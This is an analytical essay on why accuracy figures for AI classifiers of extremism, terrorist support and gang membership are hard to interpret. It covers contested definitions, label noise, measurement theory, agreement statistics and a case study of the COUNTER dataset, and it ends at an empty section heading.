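# Evaluating AI classifiers for disputed labels such as extremist, terrorist supporter and gang member

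## What these classifiers decide and why their accuracy is hard to define

A classifier is a procedure, now usually a machine-learning model, that assigns cases to categories. Many classifiers' results can be checked afterwards. The owner of an inbox knows which messages were spam, and a biopsy shows whether a program was right to read a scan as cancerous. There is often no comparable check for classifiers that put posts or people into categories such as extremist, terrorist supporter or gang member, but their makers still publish accuracy figures. *Artificial Intelligence and Online Extremism*, a survey chapter by Fernandez and Alani, describes a 2015 program built to identify supporters of the Islamic State (ISIS) on Twitter, which scored 94% on a test of 1,574 accounts. That figure measures the program's agreement with people who had sorted the same accounts by hand. It doesn't show whether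 those people sorted them correctly, and it is not obvious what "correctly" would mean.

Social media companies use such classifiers to scan posts for terrorist content and delete those they flag or pass them to a moderator. Each company has to decide what to filter for. *Down the Rabbit Hole* (Govers, Feldman and colleagues, 2021), a review of 51 detection studies, reports that Facebook, Twitter and YouTube all tie extremism to direct or indirect support for politically motivated violence against civilians, and that Facebook also includes "militarised social movements" and conspiracy networks such as QAnon.

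Police forces keep gang lists. An officer typically adds anyone who meets a set number of criteria, which may include tattoos, clothing or the company a person keeps. This kind of checklist is also a classifier, even if it is filled in on paper.

Finally, governments screen social media. Axios' *State Dept. to use AI to revoke visas of foreign students* (2025) revealed an American program called "Catch and Revoke". Officials described AI-assisted reviews of the accounts of tens of thousands of student visa holders for signs of sympathy with Hamas or other designated terrorist groups. One official said a visa could be revoked over a post that appeared to endorse the attack of October 7, 2023 and looked "pro-Hamas". The State Department will also vet the online activity of foreign journalists who apply for visas, according to The Express Tribune's *US to vet social media of foreign journalists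 applying for visas* (2026).

### Four questions under one label

People may use the label "terrorist supporter" to describe what a post says, or to claim that its author belongs to a group, sympathizes with it or will commit violence. Evidence that establishes one of these may be almost useless for establishing another.

A content classifier has to judge only the post, but even that is hard. Researchers often collect "radical" tweets by searching for certain words, and Fernandez and Alani give examples of what such a search can return. One is a news item, "Islamic State hacks Swedish radio station". Another is a tweet arguing that armed jihad is for defending Muslim nations, not for founding a caliphate. Both use Islamic State's vocabulary without promoting the group.

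Membership is a relation between a person and an organization. One study in the same survey started with a sample that comes close to membership, the Twitter accounts of 59 Western fighters whom the researchers had identified by hand as being in Syria. The researchers then added every account that followed these or was followed by them, which brought the total to 29,000. Samples built this way are likely to include reporters and academics who follow the fighters only to observe them.

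Sympathy is an attitude, so an outsider has to infer it. Another team classified 57,000 Twitter users as supporters of ISIS if they wrote the group's full name and as opponents if they abbreviated it. This may work tolerably on average, but people can also write the full name out of habit or to follow their newspaper's style guide. People can also belong to a group without sympathizing with it, as an informer does, and many sympathizers have never met a member.

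Very little of the research described as prediction is about future violence. The team that studied the 57,000 users also used their earlier tweets to predict which side they would later take. A second group predicted whether people would retweet or reply to a known pro-ISIS account. Predicting what someone will tweet can be very different from predicting an attack, as the 2019 Christchurch mosque shootings showed. New Zealand's intelligence service concluded, in a passage that Govers and colleagues quote, that the most likely way to discover the gunman's plans would have been through his manifesto, which he released only just before he attacked. His earlier posts on the forum 8chan did not meet the criteria for a search warrant. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the American agency that carries out deportations, once hoped for software that would predict whether a foreign visitor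 would become a terrorist, but it gave up the idea, according to a headline cited by the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute.

An ICE contract document about threats to the agency's staff shows how easily the four questions merge. The contractor is to look for signs that a person might carry out a threat, such as posts that depict weapons, references to violent acts, and "empathy or affiliation with a group which has violent tendencies". Content, sympathy and membership all become evidence of future violence, and the passage doesn't specify how much weight each should carry. The Intercept's *ICE Wants to Know If You're Posting Negative Things About It Online* (2025) remarked that it was unclear how a contractor would detect a "proclivity for violence"; the document mentions "social and behavioral sciences" and psychological profiles.

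The same document also asks for a running total of negative references to ICE, but a person can dislike an agency without threatening anyone. The statistics it lists for the contractor's reports are totals and trends, with no error rate. YAC News' *ICE sought real-time social media watch and daily logs of criticism* (2026) reports that ICE later hired a firm for such monitoring, in September 2025, on an order worth up to $8.19 million. The work statement behind that order asked the contractor to rate posts about the agency as positive, neutral or negative. Somebody could measure how accurately a program does that rating, but the result would be almost no evidence of how well it finds dangerous people.

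### How a classifier gets its score

To score a classifier, an evaluator compares its output for each case in a set with a *reference label*, the label the evaluator has decided to treat as correct. This label usually comes from an annotator, a person who reads the post or file and picks a category, but it can also come from a police record or a platform's decision to suspend an account. *Ground truth* is a fact about the case that would settle which label is correct. In the biopsy example the reference label and the ground truth coincide, but some classifiers have been scored on cases for which there may be no ground truth.

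Even the reference labels are often weak. Fernandez and Alani found that researchers on online radicalization tend to verify only some or none of their data. The annotators are generally students or crowdworkers, who may lack the religious or political knowledge the judgment requires.

Most classifiers give each case a score, say between 0 and 1, and flag the case if its score is above a chosen *threshold*. Lowering the threshold flags more cases, some correctly and some incorrectly.

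*Precision* is the share of flagged cases that are positive according to the reference label. *Recall* is the share of all positive cases that the classifier flags. The *false positive rate* is the share of negative cases that it wrongly flags. Fernandez and Alani warn that when the cases are people, a false positive can put an innocent person under surveillance or police investigation. The *base rate* is the share of the whole screened population that is positive.

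When few of the accounts being screened are positive, a classifier that does very well in testing can still be wrong about most of the accounts it flags. In a hypothetical example, a government screens 50,000 student accounts, of which 50 are positive, a base rate of 0.1%. The classifier has a recall of 80% and a false positive rate of 2%, so it flags 40 of the 50 positives and 999 of the other 49,950 accounts. Only 40 of the 1,039 flagged accounts are positive, a precision of just under 4%. On a test set in which half the accounts are positive, the same classifier would have a precision of nearly 98%. Some real test sets are split this way, including one in Fernandez and Alani's survey with 566 pro-ISIS and 566 anti-ISIS accounts.

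This arithmetic takes for granted that somebody can say which 50 accounts are the positive ones.

### Three ways to lack a right answer

Some labelling errors are ordinary mistakes. An annotator in a hurry might mark the headline about the Swedish radio station as ISIS propaganda, and a second, more careful reader will catch it. These errors can do a lot of damage, but the usual remedies (more annotators, better instructions, an expert for the difficult cases) work because there is a right answer for annotators to agree on. Extra care helps much less in the three situations below.

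The first is that the category is *contested*, because people define it in conflicting ways. There is no academic consensus on what extremism is, according to Torregrosa, Bello-Orgaz and colleagues (2022), in *A survey on extremism analysis using natural language processing*. They define it as a movement against a society's democratic and ethical values, which need not be violent, whereas the large platforms center their definitions on support for violence. Two annotators can therefore agree on everything a post says and implies and still label it differently, without either making a mistake. Fernandez and Alani note that experts from one country or culture may see content as radical when experts from another do not. A third expert who breaks the tie to produce a reference label is choosing a definition rather than correcting a mistake.

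A category can also be *fluid*, meaning that people enter and leave it. Someone who belonged to a gang at sixteen may have gradually left by twenty, with no clear leaving date. A police file entry that was correct when the officer wrote it would then be wrong. One study followed 727 European Twitter accounts before, during and after they showed pro-ISIS behavior, so the correct label for each account depends on the month. The signs that a classifier relies on can also become outdated. Fernandez and Alani point out that the name of a place under a group's control may mark its supporters, and then mark its opponents once the place is liberated. Of the three situations, this one looks the most tractable, since an evaluator can date each label and assess the classifier against the label for that date. But if a loose group keeps no membership list, there may be no definite day on which someone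 stopped belonging.

Lastly, a category can be *politically defined*, meaning that an authority decides what belongs in it. Whether the United States lists Hamas as a terrorist organization is a matter of public record, so anyone can check whether an annotator got it right. But the record reflects only the government's decision, and if that decision changes, the reference labels change even though the posts have not. A listing also doesn't settle what counts as supporting the listed group. In the digital rights group EFF's summary of the reports, the targets of "Catch and Revoke" range from "pro-Hamas" sentiment and "antisemitic activity" to conduct that is merely hostile in some way.

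Other labels have no definition to consult. In July 2026 the State Department announced that it would deny visas to members of "Far-Left Terrorist and other aligned groups" who had, among other things, taken part in "economic sabotage". Sledge (2026) reported in *Rubio Is Trying to Keep Leftists Out of U.S.* that the department did not answer questions about how it defined the groups. An evaluator could test a classifier for that category only against the department's own decisions, and a perfect score would mean only that the classifier had learned to imitate them.

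The label "gang member" can have all three problems. Police and residents may disagree about what makes a group of friends a gang, people join and leave the group, and a legislature can change the criteria for listing someone as a member.

### One output, two scores

Conflicting definitions can change a classifier's measured accuracy. Suppose a classifier reads 100 posts and flags 20 as extremist, and two teams then score its decisions. The first team counts a post as extremist only if it calls for violence. The second also counts posts that praise a violent group. Both teams read carefully and apply their own definitions without error.

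| | Narrow definition | Broad definition |
|---|---|---|
| Positive posts among the 100 | 15 | 40 |
| Positive posts that the classifier flags | 12 | 18 |
| Positive posts that it misses | 3 | 22 |
| Negative posts that it flags | 8 | 2 |
| Precision | 12 of 20 = 60% | 18 of 20 = 90% |
| Recall | 12 of 15 = 80% | 18 of 40 = 45% |
| False positive rate | 8 of 85 = 9.4% | 2 of 60 = 3.3% |
| Posts where output and reference label agree | 89% | 76% |

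The classifier's output is the same in both columns. The columns differ only because the two teams disagree about 25 posts that praise a violent group without calling for violence. The classifier flagged 6 of these posts, which the narrow team counts as false alarms and the broad team counts as hits. It did not flag the other 19, which the narrow team counts as correct and the broad team counts as misses.

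A company that sells this classifier could truthfully advertise either 90% precision or 80% recall, but not both together, because no single definition yields both figures. The overall share of agreement doesn't resolve this. It is higher under the narrow definition, but a program that flagged nothing would score 85% under that definition.

Adjusting the threshold does not remove the disagreement. The narrow team counts 8 of the 20 flags as wrong, so it has reason to raise the threshold, while the broad team counts 22 misses and has reason to lower it.

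## What measurement theory says about labels that cannot be checked

Psychologists and political scientists were scoring intelligence and ideology long before anyone built an extremism classifier, and they also had no correct answers to check their scores against. They developed measurement theory to judge whether such scores measure what they are supposed to. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) argues that computer scientists need it too, because many of their systems are meant to measure things that nobody can observe.

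A *construct* is the concept that a measurement is meant to capture. A person's height is easy to observe, and repeated readings from an unbiased ruler average out to the right number. Researchers cannot observe socioeconomic status directly, so they infer it from *proxies*, which are observable signs such as income. Income alone would understate the status of an artist with a large fortune and small earnings. Extremism is also not directly observable, and its proxies include slogans and suspended accounts.

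*Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025) divides measurement into four levels. The *background concept* is everything people mean by extremism. The *systematized concept* is an explicit definition in observable terms, such as "the post calls for or praises violence against civilians for a political end". The *instruments* include the annotation guidelines, the rule for combining annotators' labels and the classifier. The *measurements* are the labels and scores the instruments produce.

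These levels separate conceptual questions, such as whether praise for violence should count, from operational ones, such as whether annotators recognize praise in slang. A lawyer or a member of an affected community can debate the conceptual questions without knowing any machine learning. Wallach and colleagues complain that machine-learning researchers often go straight from the background concept to the instruments. Annotators then have to use their own definitions, which may conflict.

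Under this scheme, the annotators' labels are measurements, like a classifier's output, and someone would have to validate them before treating agreement with them as accuracy.

### Testing a measure without an answer key

*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), a paper on using language models as judges, treats random error in a measure as a problem of *reliability* and systematic error as a problem of *validity*. Jacobs and Wallach describe a New York teacher whom a statistical model scored at 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next, which suggests poor reliability. But a reliable measure can still be invalid. For example, annotators who take every Arabic religious phrase as a sign of extremism will give the same wrong labels every time.

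*Construct validity* is the degree to which a measure captures its construct. Jacobs and Wallach list seven kinds of evidence for it. Two are whether the results look plausible and whether they support what researchers already believe about the construct. The other five bear directly on disputed labels.

*Content validity* is the extent to which a measure covers the whole construct and nothing else. COMPAS, a program that scores American defendants' risk of reoffending, defines reoffending as a new arrest within two years. That leaves out crimes nobody was arrested for and includes false arrests. Similarly, a gang checklist that counts being seen with known members will include their brothers and neighbors. How the items are combined also affects content validity. If any two criteria are enough, a tattoo counts as much as a confession. Disputes over the construct make content validity harder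 to judge. Some researchers insist on a single agreed understanding before they measure anything, whereas Jacobs and Wallach ask only that researchers state which understanding they are using.

A measure has *convergent validity* if it agrees with other measures of the same construct. The comparison helps only if someone has already validated those other measures. COMPAS would probably agree with any other tool that also relied on arrests, and two classifiers trained on suspended accounts might agree because both had learned to predict suspensions.

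*Discriminant validity* asks whether the measure is picking up something else. An evaluator could check whether a classifier's scores rise with anger or piety in posts that don't support violence. Jacobs and Wallach describe a study by Obermeyer and colleagues of software that selected American patients for extra care. The software used the cost of care as a proxy for need, and only 18% of the patients it selected were Black, although racial health disparities would suggest a higher share. Black patients had cost less than white patients with similar needs, partly because they had less access to care. (Psychologists combine the convergent and discriminant comparisons in what they call the multitrait-multimethod test.)

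A measure has *predictive validity* if its scores predict something that is related to the construct but was not used to make the measure. This is a harder test than accuracy on held-out posts, where the classifier only has to predict more labels of the same kind it was trained on. A gang label could be tested against later violence, although police may look harder for violence among people who have been labeled.

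*Consequential validity* concerns what happens when people use the measure. These consequences matter to validity because a label can change the thing it measures. If officers stop listed people more often, and each stop can add another criterion to the file, then being on the list can lead to more evidence for keeping someone on it.

None of these tests gives a percentage that could replace accuracy. Wallach and colleagues consider checks against a labeled dataset useful but very narrow, and they want stronger evidence when the stakes are high.

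### When a record stands in for the fact

Many reference labels come from records that an organization made for its own purposes. *Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes *Y\**, the unobserved outcome that decision-makers care about, from *Y*, the recorded proxy that a model learns to predict. For example, *Y\** might be gang membership and *Y* an entry in a police file. High accuracy on *Y* shows that the model can predict police entries, but how well it identifies gang members depends on how *Y* relates to *Y\**.

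Guerdan and colleagues identify five sources of bias in that relationship, and at least three are easy to imagine here. One is measurement error, as when an officer mistakes a fashion for gang clothing. Another is that organizations often see an outcome only for the action they took. A government that revokes a student's visa, for example, never learns what the student would have done if allowed to stay. A third is that decisions can change the outcome, as when a platform suspends an account and so prevents later posts that might have shown whether it was right. More annotators would help with the misread clothing but could not supply those missing posts.

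### Contested or merely ill defined

All this assumes a *Y\** that people could agree on in principle. The philosopher W. B. Gallie doubted that they always can. *Essentially Contested Concepts* (Gallie, 1956) describes concepts whose proper use inevitably involves endless disputes about that use, with respectable arguments on each side. He illustrates this with an imaginary bowling championship that has no points and no judges. The teams all play the same game, but one bowls for speed and another for direction, and each team's supporters sincerely call their own team "the champions" because they think it plays best.

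Gallie gives five conditions that define an essentially contested concept. The concept must express a value judgment about an achievement. The achievement must have several parts, and people must be able to rank those parts differently. What counts as an achievement must be able to change with circumstances. Each side must know that others contest its use of the concept and have some grasp of the others' criteria. Democracy is one of Gallie's examples, since people can give priority to the power to remove governments, equal access to office, or active participation.

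Two more conditions separate a contested concept from a confused one, where people argue only because they use one word for two different things. All sides must trace their use of the concept to an exemplar whose authority they all accept, and it must be plausible that their competition helps sustain or develop what the exemplar achieved.

Extremism is at least partly a confused concept. Dono, Alzate and Sabucedo (2024), in *Slicing the Gordian Knot of Political Extremism*, found that researchers use the word both for a willingness to impose one's politics by undemocratic means and for holding very strong views, or views far from the center. Dono and colleagues think using one word for both is like equating tennis with baseball because players hit a ball in each. The British Academy's *What is extremism?* draws a similar line between extremism of methods and extremism of ideology. An evaluator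 can deal with this confusion by splitting the label in two and scoring each separately.

With this split, scholars who study the imposing kind still disagree about whether it has to be violent. Dono and colleagues conclude that it is a violent position, but they define violence broadly, to include psychological harm and deprivation. Someone who thinks violence means physical attack can understand that definition and still reject it.

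Gallie's conditions fit this remaining dispute fairly well. The term expresses a judgment, although it condemns, and Gallie wrote about terms for achievements. It has several parts that people weigh differently, and most people who use the term would probably accept fascism as an exemplar. The last condition, that competition between definitions improves something, is doubtful because it is hard to see what would improve in the case of extremism. Gallie wondered whether such competition might just inflame conflict even in the case of democracy. So extremism looks like an ill-defined word that would still name a contested concept after its definition was clarified.

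The evidence on terrorism also suggests that better wording would not be enough. In *Defining Terrorism*, Lucić, Bilandžić and Pandžić (2026) analyzed 470 definitions and found that the core elements, including violence, political aims and fear, were much the same before and after September 11, 2001. They attribute the lack of a universal definition less to conceptual ambiguity than to the term's political and normative character. However, definitions often omit parts of this core. In an earlier survey of 109 experts that they describe, 83.5% of the definitions included violence or force, 65% included political motives and 51% included fear or terror.

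Schmid, in *Defining Terrorism*, calls terrorism an essentially contested concept because it involves moral judgment, and Rigstad (2008), in *The Senses of Terrorism*, agrees that it has all the hallmarks of one. Rigstad adds that simply stipulating a definition, even a value-neutral one, gives dissenters no reason to accept it. An evaluator can still check labels against a stipulated definition, but a high score will not persuade anyone who rejects that definition.

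Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues (2024), in *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift*, make a similar distinction about annotation. There may be no ground truth because the instructions are unclear, or because reasonable people who understand them still disagree. Fleisig and colleagues also warn against treating the average label as the truth, since an annotator who disagrees with it may know the community in question better than the majority does.

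### What wrong labels do to a score

Suppose for now that every post does have a correct label, either extremist or not. A classifier is right with probability *a*, an annotator is right with probability *b*, and their errors are independent, so that knowing one is wrong tells you nothing about the other. They agree when both are right, which has probability *ab*. They also agree when both are wrong, because with only two labels there is only one wrong answer, and this has probability (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*). The expected agreement is therefore

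*ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*).

If a classifier is right 95% of the time and annotators are right 80% of the time, an evaluator who takes the annotators' labels as correct will report an accuracy of 0.76 + 0.01 = 0.77, or 77%. Even a perfect classifier would score only 80%. The annotators' errors also make good and bad classifiers look more alike. A classifier that is right 90% of the time would score 74%, so a real gap of five points shrinks to three.

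If the evaluator somehow knows *b*, and the errors are independent, they can solve the formula for *a*. If *m* is the measured agreement, then *a* = (*m* + *b* − 1) / (2*b* − 1), which recovers the 0.95 here. When *b* is 0.5, the formula divides by zero and *a* can't be recovered, because coin-flip labels carry no information.

A classifier that has learned to copy the annotators, mistakes included, would score 100% against their labels but be right 80% of the time. It would score 23 points higher than the more accurate classifier.

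Without independence, a classifier's agreement with the labels is compatible with a wide range of accuracies. For example, suppose 20 of 100 posts have wrong labels, and a classifier disagrees with 23 of the 100 labels. If those 23 include all 20 wrong labels, the classifier has made 3 mistakes. If they include none of them, it has made 43, which are the 23 correct labels it disagreed with and the 20 wrong labels it agreed with. Its measured agreement is 77% in both cases, but its accuracy could be anywhere from 57% to 97%.

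Label errors distort measured performance even more when positives are rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 posts are extremist and a perfect classifier flags exactly those. The annotators miss 10 of them and wrongly mark 2% of the other 9,900, or 198 posts. That makes 288 positive reference labels, of which the classifier has flagged 90, so its measured recall is 31% even though its true recall is 100%.

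A model similar to the copying classifier exists. Kucharski, in *When is the 'ground truth' not quite the whole truth?*, looked at a dataset of 58,000 Reddit comments that people had tagged with emotions. The dataset's makers kept a tag if at least two annotators had chosen it. A model trained on these tags matched them better than 87% of the annotators did. Kucharski explains that the model had at best learned the aggregation rule, rather than how to understand emotions better than people do.

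### Estimating error rates without ground truth

The correction formula requires *b*, and finding *b* seems to require the missing answers. Two statistical methods instead estimate *b* from patterns of agreement.

Dawid and Skene published theirs in 1979, for cases that several annotators have labeled. Bonagiri, Anderias and colleagues (2026), in *STABLEVAL*, use a modern version to rank AI systems, and it works like this:

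1. Take the majority vote as a provisional answer for each post. Use it to estimate the base rate, and assume to begin with that every annotator is mostly right.
2. For each post, calculate the probability that it is positive, given its labels and the current estimate of each annotator's error rates.
3. Re-estimate the base rate and each annotator's error rates, using those probabilities as if they were fractions of posts.
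4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

To work through step 2 for one post, suppose the current estimate of the base rate is 30%. An annotator, Ana, is estimated to catch 90% of positives and wrongly mark 10% of negatives as positive, and two others are each estimated to catch 60% and wrongly mark 30%. Ana labels the post extremist and the others don't. The probability that a post is positive and gets these labels is 0.3 × 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.0432. The probability that it is negative and gets them is 0.7 × 0.1 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.0343. Given these labels, the probability that the post is positive is therefore 0.0432 / (0.0432 + 0.0343), or about 56%, so Ana's label narrowly outweighs the other two. In step 3, the post counts as 0.56 of a positive that Ana caught and 0.44 of a negative that she wrongly marked.

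When the true labels are unknown, it takes at least three annotators to estimate the base rate and each annotator's two error rates. With three annotators, there are seven unknowns. Their yes-or-no labels can form eight patterns, whose frequencies add up to 100%, so the data also provide seven independent numbers. Two annotators provide only three numbers for five unknowns.

Hui and Walter showed in 1980 how to estimate error rates with only two tests, by adding a second population with a different base rate. They wrote about diagnostic tests, but the method can also treat a classifier and an annotator as the two tests. Each population supplies three independent numbers, which gives six degrees of freedom for six unknowns: the two base rates and two error rates each for the classifier and the annotator.

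The counts below are invented. They come from 1,000 posts on a forum known for propaganda and 1,000 from a general platform.

| | Forum | General platform |
|---|---|---|
| Both say extremist | 365 | 81 |
| Only the classifier does | 85 | 89 |
| Only the annotator does | 135 | 99 |
| Neither does | 415 | 731 |

Every count is the sum of two groups. The 365, for instance, are the forum's real positives that both raters correctly marked, plus its negatives that both wrongly marked. Writing each count this way gives a set of equations with only one sensible solution. The base rates are 50% and 10%, the classifier catches 80% of positives, the annotator catches 90%, and each wrongly marks 10% of negatives. The only other solution swaps "extremist" and "not extremist", which would mean both raters are wrong most of the time.

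Both methods estimate error rates without knowing the correct label of any post, but they assume that each post has one hidden true label and that raters' errors are independent once that label is fixed. Hui and Walter's method also requires each rater's error rates to be the same in both populations. That seems doubtful here, because a forum full of arguments about jihad offers many more chances for a false alarm than a platform full of holiday photos, and an annotator who knows where a post came from may read it differently. With six unknowns and six degrees of freedom, no data are left over to test these assumptions, although an impossible estimate, such as a negative error rate, would be a warning.

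### When the errors are shared

Independence is the assumption most likely to fail for labels like "extremist", because people pick up the same stereotypes. Lucić and colleagues cite research by Hase showing that news media readily call Islamist violence terrorism but rarely use the word for attacks by the far right or far left. Annotators who learned the word from the news could easily use it the same way, and so could a language model trained on news text.

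Suppose 200 of 1,000 posts are extremist by the definition in use. A slogan appears in 150 of these and in 100 harmless posts. Three annotators all label a post extremist if it contains the slogan and harmless if it doesn't, except that each departs from this rule at random 5% of the time. Given enough data of this kind, the Dawid-Skene method will produce the figures in the middle column.

| | Estimated | Actual |
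|---|---|---|
| Posts that are extremist | 25% | 20% |
| Positives that each annotator catches | 95% | 72.5% |
| Negatives that each wrongly marks | 5% | 16.25% |

The hidden category that best explains the labels is "contains the slogan", so the method treats that as the truth and rates the annotators as excellent. Because this category fits the data perfectly, a statistical check of the fit would not reveal the error. Hiring more annotators with the same stereotype would only make the wrong answer look more certain. Bonagiri and colleagues prove that their rankings become stable as labeled items accumulate, but the proof assumes a correctly specified model, which this one isn't. Statisticians can add shared errors to such a model, but this adds more unknowns. Outside evidence would help more, such as an annotator who knows what else the slogan is used for.

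### Choosing between definitions

As Kucharski points out, the Dawid-Skene method still assumes a single underlying label. A contested concept may not have one. A later paper from Guerdan's group, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025), studies language models that grade other systems' output, in cases where an item has several defensible ratings but raters may give only one. The model that looks best when raters must choose one rating can be among the worst when they may mark every rating they consider correct, because people and models settle ambiguous cases differently. A human who finds two labels defensible might give the item's author the benefit of the doubt where a model does not. The forced choice then records a disagreement that neither would have had to express if they could have marked both labels.

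The problem is worse when annotators use different definitions, because the Dawid-Skene method can count the difference as annotator error. In the earlier example of 100 posts, 15 call for violence, 25 only praise a violent group and 60 do neither. Suppose three annotators apply the narrow definition to all the posts, two apply the broad one, and nobody makes a mistake. Starting from the majority vote, the method converges on the narrow definition's labels as the truth and estimates that the two broad readers wrongly mark 25 of 85 negatives, or 29%. If a broad reader replaces one of the narrow readers, the method converges on the broad definition's labels instead and estimates that the two remaining narrow readers miss 25 of 40 positives, or 62.5%.

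The posts are the same in both cases, and only the annotators the evaluator hired differ. Jacobs and Wallach argue that disputes over how to understand a construct are disputes about values, and that mathematical language keeps the people a system affects from taking part in them. Here, a dispute about whether praise counts as extremism would be reported as a 29% error rate, as though two annotators had been careless.

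## Experiments in which several people label the same posts

Measuring how much annotators disagree about extremism requires several people to label the same posts, and the makers of many extremism datasets skipped that step. Fernandez, Asif and Alani (2018) report in *Online Radicalisation* that researchers have commonly counted accounts as radical because they used certain terms, shared certain material, followed or commented on known radical accounts, or had been blocked. One project used 76,000 tweets from supposed ISIS supporters that the hacker collective Anonymous had supplied. Fernandez and colleagues also cite a BBC story about an Anonymous list of ISIS accounts that included Barack Obama and BBC News.

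Each shortcut introduces its own flaw into the reference labels. One team took its positive examples from tweets that contained pro-ISIS terms, so a classifier could do well on them by detecting those terms alone. Another used more than 3 million tweets from about 25,000 accounts that Twitter had suspended. A positive label in that dataset records Twitter's decision to suspend the account, and other researchers cannot reread the posts once the platform has removed them. Talat, Schlichtkrull and colleagues (2025) observe in *Pathways to Radicalisation* that computational studies often leave their definition of radicalization implicit. When a study does this, its shortcut for labeling posts determines in practice what counts as radicalization.

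Other datasets were labeled by only a few people. In *Predicting the descent into extremism and terrorism*, Lane, Holmes and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier at the British defense company QinetiQ on 839 Wikiquote quotations from 48 terrorists, extremists, politicians and Islamic campaigners against violence. Three members of one team rated the quotations in random order, without seeing the speakers' names or discussing the quotations. The researchers combined the ratings into one label per quotation, which gave 681 centrist, 130 extremist and 28 terrorist quotations. They don't report how often the raters agreed.

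Hiding the names was sensible, since a rater who knows that Osama bin Laden is speaking may read a bland sentence differently. But the raters' definitions describe people. A terrorist, for example, is a "criminal with an ideological motive", and a rater can't tell from an anonymous quotation whether the speaker is a criminal. When the researchers also labeled the speakers, they found that only 25% of the statements by terrorists were labeled terrorist, while 22% were labeled centrist.

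The classifier detected 97% of the terrorist quotations and wrongly flagged 5% of the rest. Only 28 quotations were labeled terrorist, so each one changes the detection rate by 3.6 points. The classifier flagged 27 of them correctly and about 41 of the other 811 wrongly, so its precision was only about 40%. At best, a test against these labels can show that a program learned to imitate how three colleagues read the sayings of well-known people. Lane and colleagues want to detect who is likely to become involved in terrorism, but nobody labeled the quotations by whether their speakers later did.

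### Agreement beyond chance

Even if Lane and colleagues had reported 90% agreement among their raters, the figure would have been hard to interpret, because raters who call nearly every quotation centrist will agree most of the time even if they never agree on which quotations are terrorist.

*Kappa* corrects for this. Let *A* be the share of posts on which two annotators agree, and *C* the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each of them uses each label. Then

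kappa = (*A* − *C*) / (1 − *C*).

Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0.

Suppose two annotators each flag 10 of 100 posts as extremist and agree on 90 posts. If they flagged at random at that rate, they would both flag a given post with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 and both pass it with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, so *C* is 0.01 + 0.81 = 0.82. Kappa is then (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44. It is this low because 85 of the 90 agreements are on posts that neither annotator flagged, and they agree on only 5 of the 10 posts that each flagged.

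The two annotators in *Unifying Models of Intergroup Hostility in Online Discourse* (2026) agreed on 93% of posts for both "action orientation" and "negative evaluation", but kappa was 0.50 for the first label and 0.73 for the second. Based on these figures, chance alone would have produced about 86% agreement on action orientation and 74% on negative evaluation.

Kappa can also be low despite high agreement when positives are rare. *Tackling Hate Speech in Low-resource Languages with Context Experts* (2023) gives the example of a batch with one hateful post in 100. If one annotator catches it and the other doesn't, they agree 99% of the time, but kappa is 0. The counts are therefore worth publishing alongside kappa. *Fleiss' kappa* extends the measure to three or more annotators, and *Krippendorff's alpha* is a similar measure with the same maximum of 1.

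### One dataset, three sets of labels

COUNTER, a dataset of about 7,800 posts in English, French and Arabic, provides some of the most direct evidence on extremism. A contractor collected the posts by keyword from sources including Facebook, Twitter, Telegram, Reddit and 4chan (Riabi, Mouilleron and colleagues, 2024, *Beyond Dataset Creation*). Far-right content dominates in English and French, and jihadist content in Arabic.

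The contractor gave each post two main labels. *Radicalization level* runs through six steps: neutral content, radical views, propaganda, association with radical groups, dehumanizing language and calls for action against others. *Call for action* has five steps, from "negative" to "very high", depending on how strongly the post urges specific actions.

Riabi and colleagues knew little about how the contractor had worked, so they had two trained linguists relabel the French posts and a sample of the English ones. Both women are native French speakers who are fluent in English. One is between 25 and 30, North African and a practicing Muslim, and the other is between 40 and 45, European and Catholic. Agreement, measured by kappa, was as follows.

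| | French (2,624 posts) | English (921 posts) |
|---|---|---|
| Radicalization level, all three | 0.50 | 0.26 |
| Call for action, all three | 0.43 | 0.13 |
| Call for action, the two linguists | 0.42 | 0.17 |
| Call for action, younger linguist and contractor | 0.35 | 0.17 |
| Call for action, older linguist and contractor | 0.63 | 0.17 |

The English figures are very low, but they may exaggerate the disagreement. Ordinary kappa counts a dispute between "high" and "very high" as heavily as one between "negative" and "very high". The linguists were also working in a second language, and they found the English posts much cruder and more violent than the French ones. On the French calls to action, the older linguist agreed far more with the contractor than with her colleague, but on radicalization level she agreed slightly more with her colleague (0.58 against 0.51). With only one person of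 each background, it is impossible to tell whether religion, age or temperament explains these differences.

Riabi and colleagues then tested how much the choice of labels affects a classifier's score. They trained the same model on different sets of French call-for-action labels and scored each version against three sets: the contractor's own labels, the majority vote of the contractor and the two linguists (with ties broken at random), and labels produced by *MACE*. MACE is a statistical method similar to Dawid-Skene that treats annotators as either knowing the true label or guessing.

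The scores are *macro-F1*. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is closer to the lower of the two. For example, a precision of 60% and a recall of 80% give an F1 of 69%. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the five levels, so a rare level counts as much as a common one.

| Labels used in training | Scored on contractor's labels | Scored on MACE labels | Scored on majority labels |
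|---|---|---|---|
| Contractor | 65.65 | 50.25 | 52.57 |
| MACE | 53.21 | 57.92 | 57.63 |
| Majority | 53.53 | 55.59 | 56.73 |

The model trained on the contractor's labels scores 15 points lower on the same posts when it is evaluated against MACE labels instead of the contractor's. It beats the MACE-trained model by 12 points on the contractor's labels but trails it by almost 8 on the MACE labels. For comparison, *IYKYK* (de Kock, Talat and colleagues, 2025) reports state-of-the-art results on the English part of COUNTER, with improvements of 3.6% and 5.2% in macro-F1.

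The label sets aren't independent, because the contractor's labels are one of the three inputs to both the majority vote and MACE. Kappa between the contractor's labels and the MACE labels is 0.70, which many researchers would consider good agreement. Riabi and colleagues suggest that the contractor read the posts more uniformly and perhaps more strictly. That could explain why the contractor's labels are easiest for a model to learn, but it isn't evidence that they are more correct.

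### Where annotators draw the line

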